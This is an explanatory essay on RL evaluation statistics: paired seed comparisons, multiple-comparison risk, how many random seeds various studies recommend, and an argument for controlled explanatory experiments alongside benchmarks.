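Researchers often compare two algorithms by checking whether the algorithms' confidence intervals overlap, but this can miss a consistent difference. In the invented scores below, each seed gives both algorithms the same starting positions.

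| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm C | 50 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 50 to 90 |
| Algorithm D | 45 | 66 | 84 | 57 | 73 | 65 | 46 to 84 |
| C − D | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 to 7 |

The two algorithms' separate intervals overlap almost completely, but algorithm C scores higher on every seed, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. Some seeds are hard for both algorithms, and subtracting one score from the other on each seed removes that shared difficulty. Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting the difference and its interval over the whole learning curve. The plot also shows the size of the gap, which a significance test does not.

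Pairing works only if the two runs share some of their randomness. Many programs use one random number generator for everything. If C has a larger network than D, it draws more random numbers to set its initial weights, so the two agents start in different places even with the same seed. Patterson and colleagues advise giving the environment and the agent separate generators. Even then, agents that learn differently will soon see different data, and the benefit of a shared start may fade.

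Comparing many algorithms also raises the risk of false positives. With five comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one can approach 25%. The standard correction divides the level by the number of comparisons, which increases the number of runs needed. Patterson and colleagues prefer to make fewer comparisons. For example, a researcher testing a new way of sampling the replay buffer could compare DQN with and without it, and leave out other families of algorithms.

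### How many seeds

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two groups of five HalfCheetah runs, all from the same DDPG program. A standard test still gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval put the gap between the groups at 259 to 1,564 points. Colas et al. then repeatedly drew two random groups of five from 42 runs of one algorithm. The bootstrap found a false difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, came closer to 5%.

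They then worked through an example of choosing the number of seeds. In a pilot study with five seeds, two versions of DDPG averaged 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The test would miss a true gap of that size 51% of the time with five seeds per version and 19% of the time with ten. They ran ten and found a significant difference (p = 0.0037).

A pilot with only a few runs often underestimates the standard deviation, which makes the recommended number of seeds too low. In one calculation, a plausible error reduced that number from 17 to 7. Colas and colleagues therefore advise running at least 20 pilot runs and using more seeds than the calculation prescribes. They also advise against using a bootstrap test with fewer than 20 seeds.

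Ranking many algorithms takes far more runs. In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024), Jordan, White and colleagues ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments and treated the results as the truth. They simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sample sizes. The bootstrap intervals became reliable with between 10 and 100 seeds per algorithm-environment pair, depending on how the environments were weighted. They recommend at least 100. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 or more, unless one algorithm was clearly better in every environment.

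Protecting a ranking against the choice of weights makes it less precise. In the X and Y example, Y's probability of improvement is 60% if the four games count equally, but 40% if game 4 counts for half. Jordan and colleagues therefore also tested weights from a two-player game, in which one player chooses the algorithm and the other chooses the weights that make it look worst. No algorithm can then come first merely because the weights favour it. But with 100 seeds, the average interval was 0.183 wide with these weights and 0.150 with equal weights, on a scale where scores mostly lie between 0 and 1.

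Scott Jordan and colleagues proposed a percentile-based evaluation in 2020. Much like the common scale of the cross-environment benchmark, it replaces each score with the share of a rival's runs that did no better. On game 4, every run of X gets 1 and every run of Y gets 0. They also proposed treating hyperparameters as unknown and drawing them at random for each run, so that algorithms that are hard to tune score lower. With percentiles, a catastrophic run has no more effect than any other last-place run. This keeps the ranking stable but hides whether the run lost 4 points or 400, which a user may want to know.

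Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds in *CRAX*, a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, because they found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly afterwards. Intervals for normally distributed scores always narrow in roughly this way. The half-width is about 2.5 standard deviations with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten, and halving it again takes about 33. The slower narrowing after five seeds therefore does not show that ten seeds can detect the differences between the algorithms, because that depends on how large the differences are.

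Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, uses the formula from the grid-world audit to calculate how many seeds language-model experiments need. For two independent groups of runs, 2σ² replaces the variance of the paired gap, where σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. Verma measured σ at about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per group, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. Few language-model studies use close to that many seeds.

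The counts apply only to experiments with a similar σ. If σ were 2 points instead of 5, a 2-point gain would need 16 seeds. Reducing the variation can therefore take less compute than adding runs. In Verma's experiments, a version of the model with compressed, 4-bit weights had about a third of the standard deviation, which cut the number of seeds needed in one case from 56 to about 7.

| Source | Comparison | Seeds |
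|---|---|---|
| Colas and colleagues | Two algorithms on one task | At least 20 in the pilot |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Interquartile mean over 26 games | About 10 per game |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Median over 26 games | 50 to 100 per game |
| Patterson and colleagues | One algorithm on one task | 5 is almost never enough, and 30 may not be |
| Jordan and colleagues | Ranking eight algorithms | 100, and sometimes 1,000 or more |
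| Tomilin and colleagues | Eight algorithms on eight tasks | 10 |
| Verma | Gain of 2 points for a language model | About 99 |

The gap between 10 and 100 seeds is probably due as much to the choice of summary statistic as to the tasks. Jordan and colleagues use the mean because they want the lower tail to count, and estimating a mean accurately takes enough runs to include the rare failures. The interquartile mean needs fewer runs partly because it excludes those failures.

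### Experiments that explain

Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should rely much less on rankings and more on scientific testing, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Of the 144 empirical papers they surveyed from NeurIPS 2022, 91% compared performance on benchmarks and 35% included such an experiment. Patterson and colleagues argue for the same change, as does Castro.

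Their argument also holds when compute is plentiful. Running 1,000 seeds of every algorithm on every Atari game would show which algorithm was best on those games with those settings, but not why, so a reader with a different problem could only guess whether the result would hold there. To show that one algorithm is generally better, a researcher would have to define the range of problems on which people might use it. Nobody has done this, and testing across such a range would probably be impossible. An explanation, by contrast, includes the conditions under which it applies.

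Patterson and colleagues give the deadly triad as an example. Algorithms that learn value estimates can diverge when they learn partly from their own predictions, use data from a different policy, and approximate values with a function such as a neural network. Someone with a new problem can check for all three features without finding a similar benchmark. Researchers established the result with tiny, purpose-built environments, including one with seven states.

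Jordan and colleagues demonstrate the approach on a small grid of four rooms. One goal is ten steps from the start and gives a reward of 5, and another is 17 steps away and gives 10. They compare exploration methods added to Sarsa(λ). One gives a bonus for rarely tried actions, equal to β/√n after n attempts, so the bonus after 100 attempts is a tenth of the bonus after one. Another starts each episode in a state the agent has visited before, favouring rarely visited ones. A state with one visit is 100 times as likely to be chosen as a state with 100.

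Jordan and colleagues used 100 runs per method and measured how far the agent's values were from the best possible values across all states, as well as the return from the usual starting point, which is all a benchmark would have recorded. The exploration methods improved the policy over more of the grid. Those that changed the starting state helped most, doing about as well as starting anywhere at random. None came close to the best values everywhere. They suspect that a fixed learning rate was partly responsible, which another experiment could test.

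Such experiments can still take a lot of compute, and this one also used 100 runs per method. But researchers can choose a question that fits the compute they have. If they have enough for only one long run, they can save the agent partway through, switch the exploration method for a short time, measure the effect and restore the saved copy. Patterson and colleagues compare this with a laboratory that can afford only one rat and so should choose a different experiment instead of drawing conclusions about the species.

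The claim that explanations transfer better than rankings is plausible, and the deadly triad is a good example, but it is weakly supported because none of the three papers tests it. The four-room experiment used a table of values instead of a neural network, and its findings might not hold with a network. Castro gives some support by citing earlier work in which insights from carefully designed experiments in small environments carried over to Atari.

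### What benchmarks are still good for

Benchmarks have a good record of directing research. Tomilin and colleagues credit the ImageNet image collection with encouraging convolutional networks, and the Arcade Learning Environment with supporting the development of DQN. A shared task also lets people notice when something new has become possible. Patterson and colleagues accept this for challenge problems, which no existing algorithm handles well and for which a demonstration can be enough without a ranking. They object that reviewers later tend to keep demanding gains on the same tasks, even as those gains shrink, and to dismiss simpler experiments.

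Old, well-understood benchmarks also help researchers find faults. On Mountain Car, Sarsa(λ) with hand-designed features finds a good policy in about a dozen episodes, so a researcher whose new algorithm takes far longer knows that something needs attention. Castro similarly defends Atari because reviewers know the games, the games differ widely, and professional designers made them for human players, so no researcher could shape them to suit an algorithm. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks as a check that an idea still works outside a controlled experiment. This check supports a weaker claim than a ranking does, so it can use fewer runs.

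Broad benchmarks can also correct narrow experiments. Exploration researchers concentrated for years on a few Atari games where rewards are hard to find and bonuses for rarely visited states worked well. In 2020, Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues showed that simple random exploration did better across the whole Atari suite. Researchers who choose an environment to display one mechanism can easily overestimate how much it matters elsewhere.

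Faster simulators may weaken the argument that many runs take too much computing time. Training on the CRAX benchmark is up to 200 times as fast as on comparable older ones, which makes it practical to run many seeds on those tasks. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that more computing power will solve the problem, because researchers tend to move on to harder tasks as computers improve. Even with faster training, there may be no clear winner. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven methods for safe learning on eight tasks, and none was best on all of them. Someone choosing a method for a robot would learn more from the results for each task, including how often each method broke the safety limit, than from the methods' average ranks.
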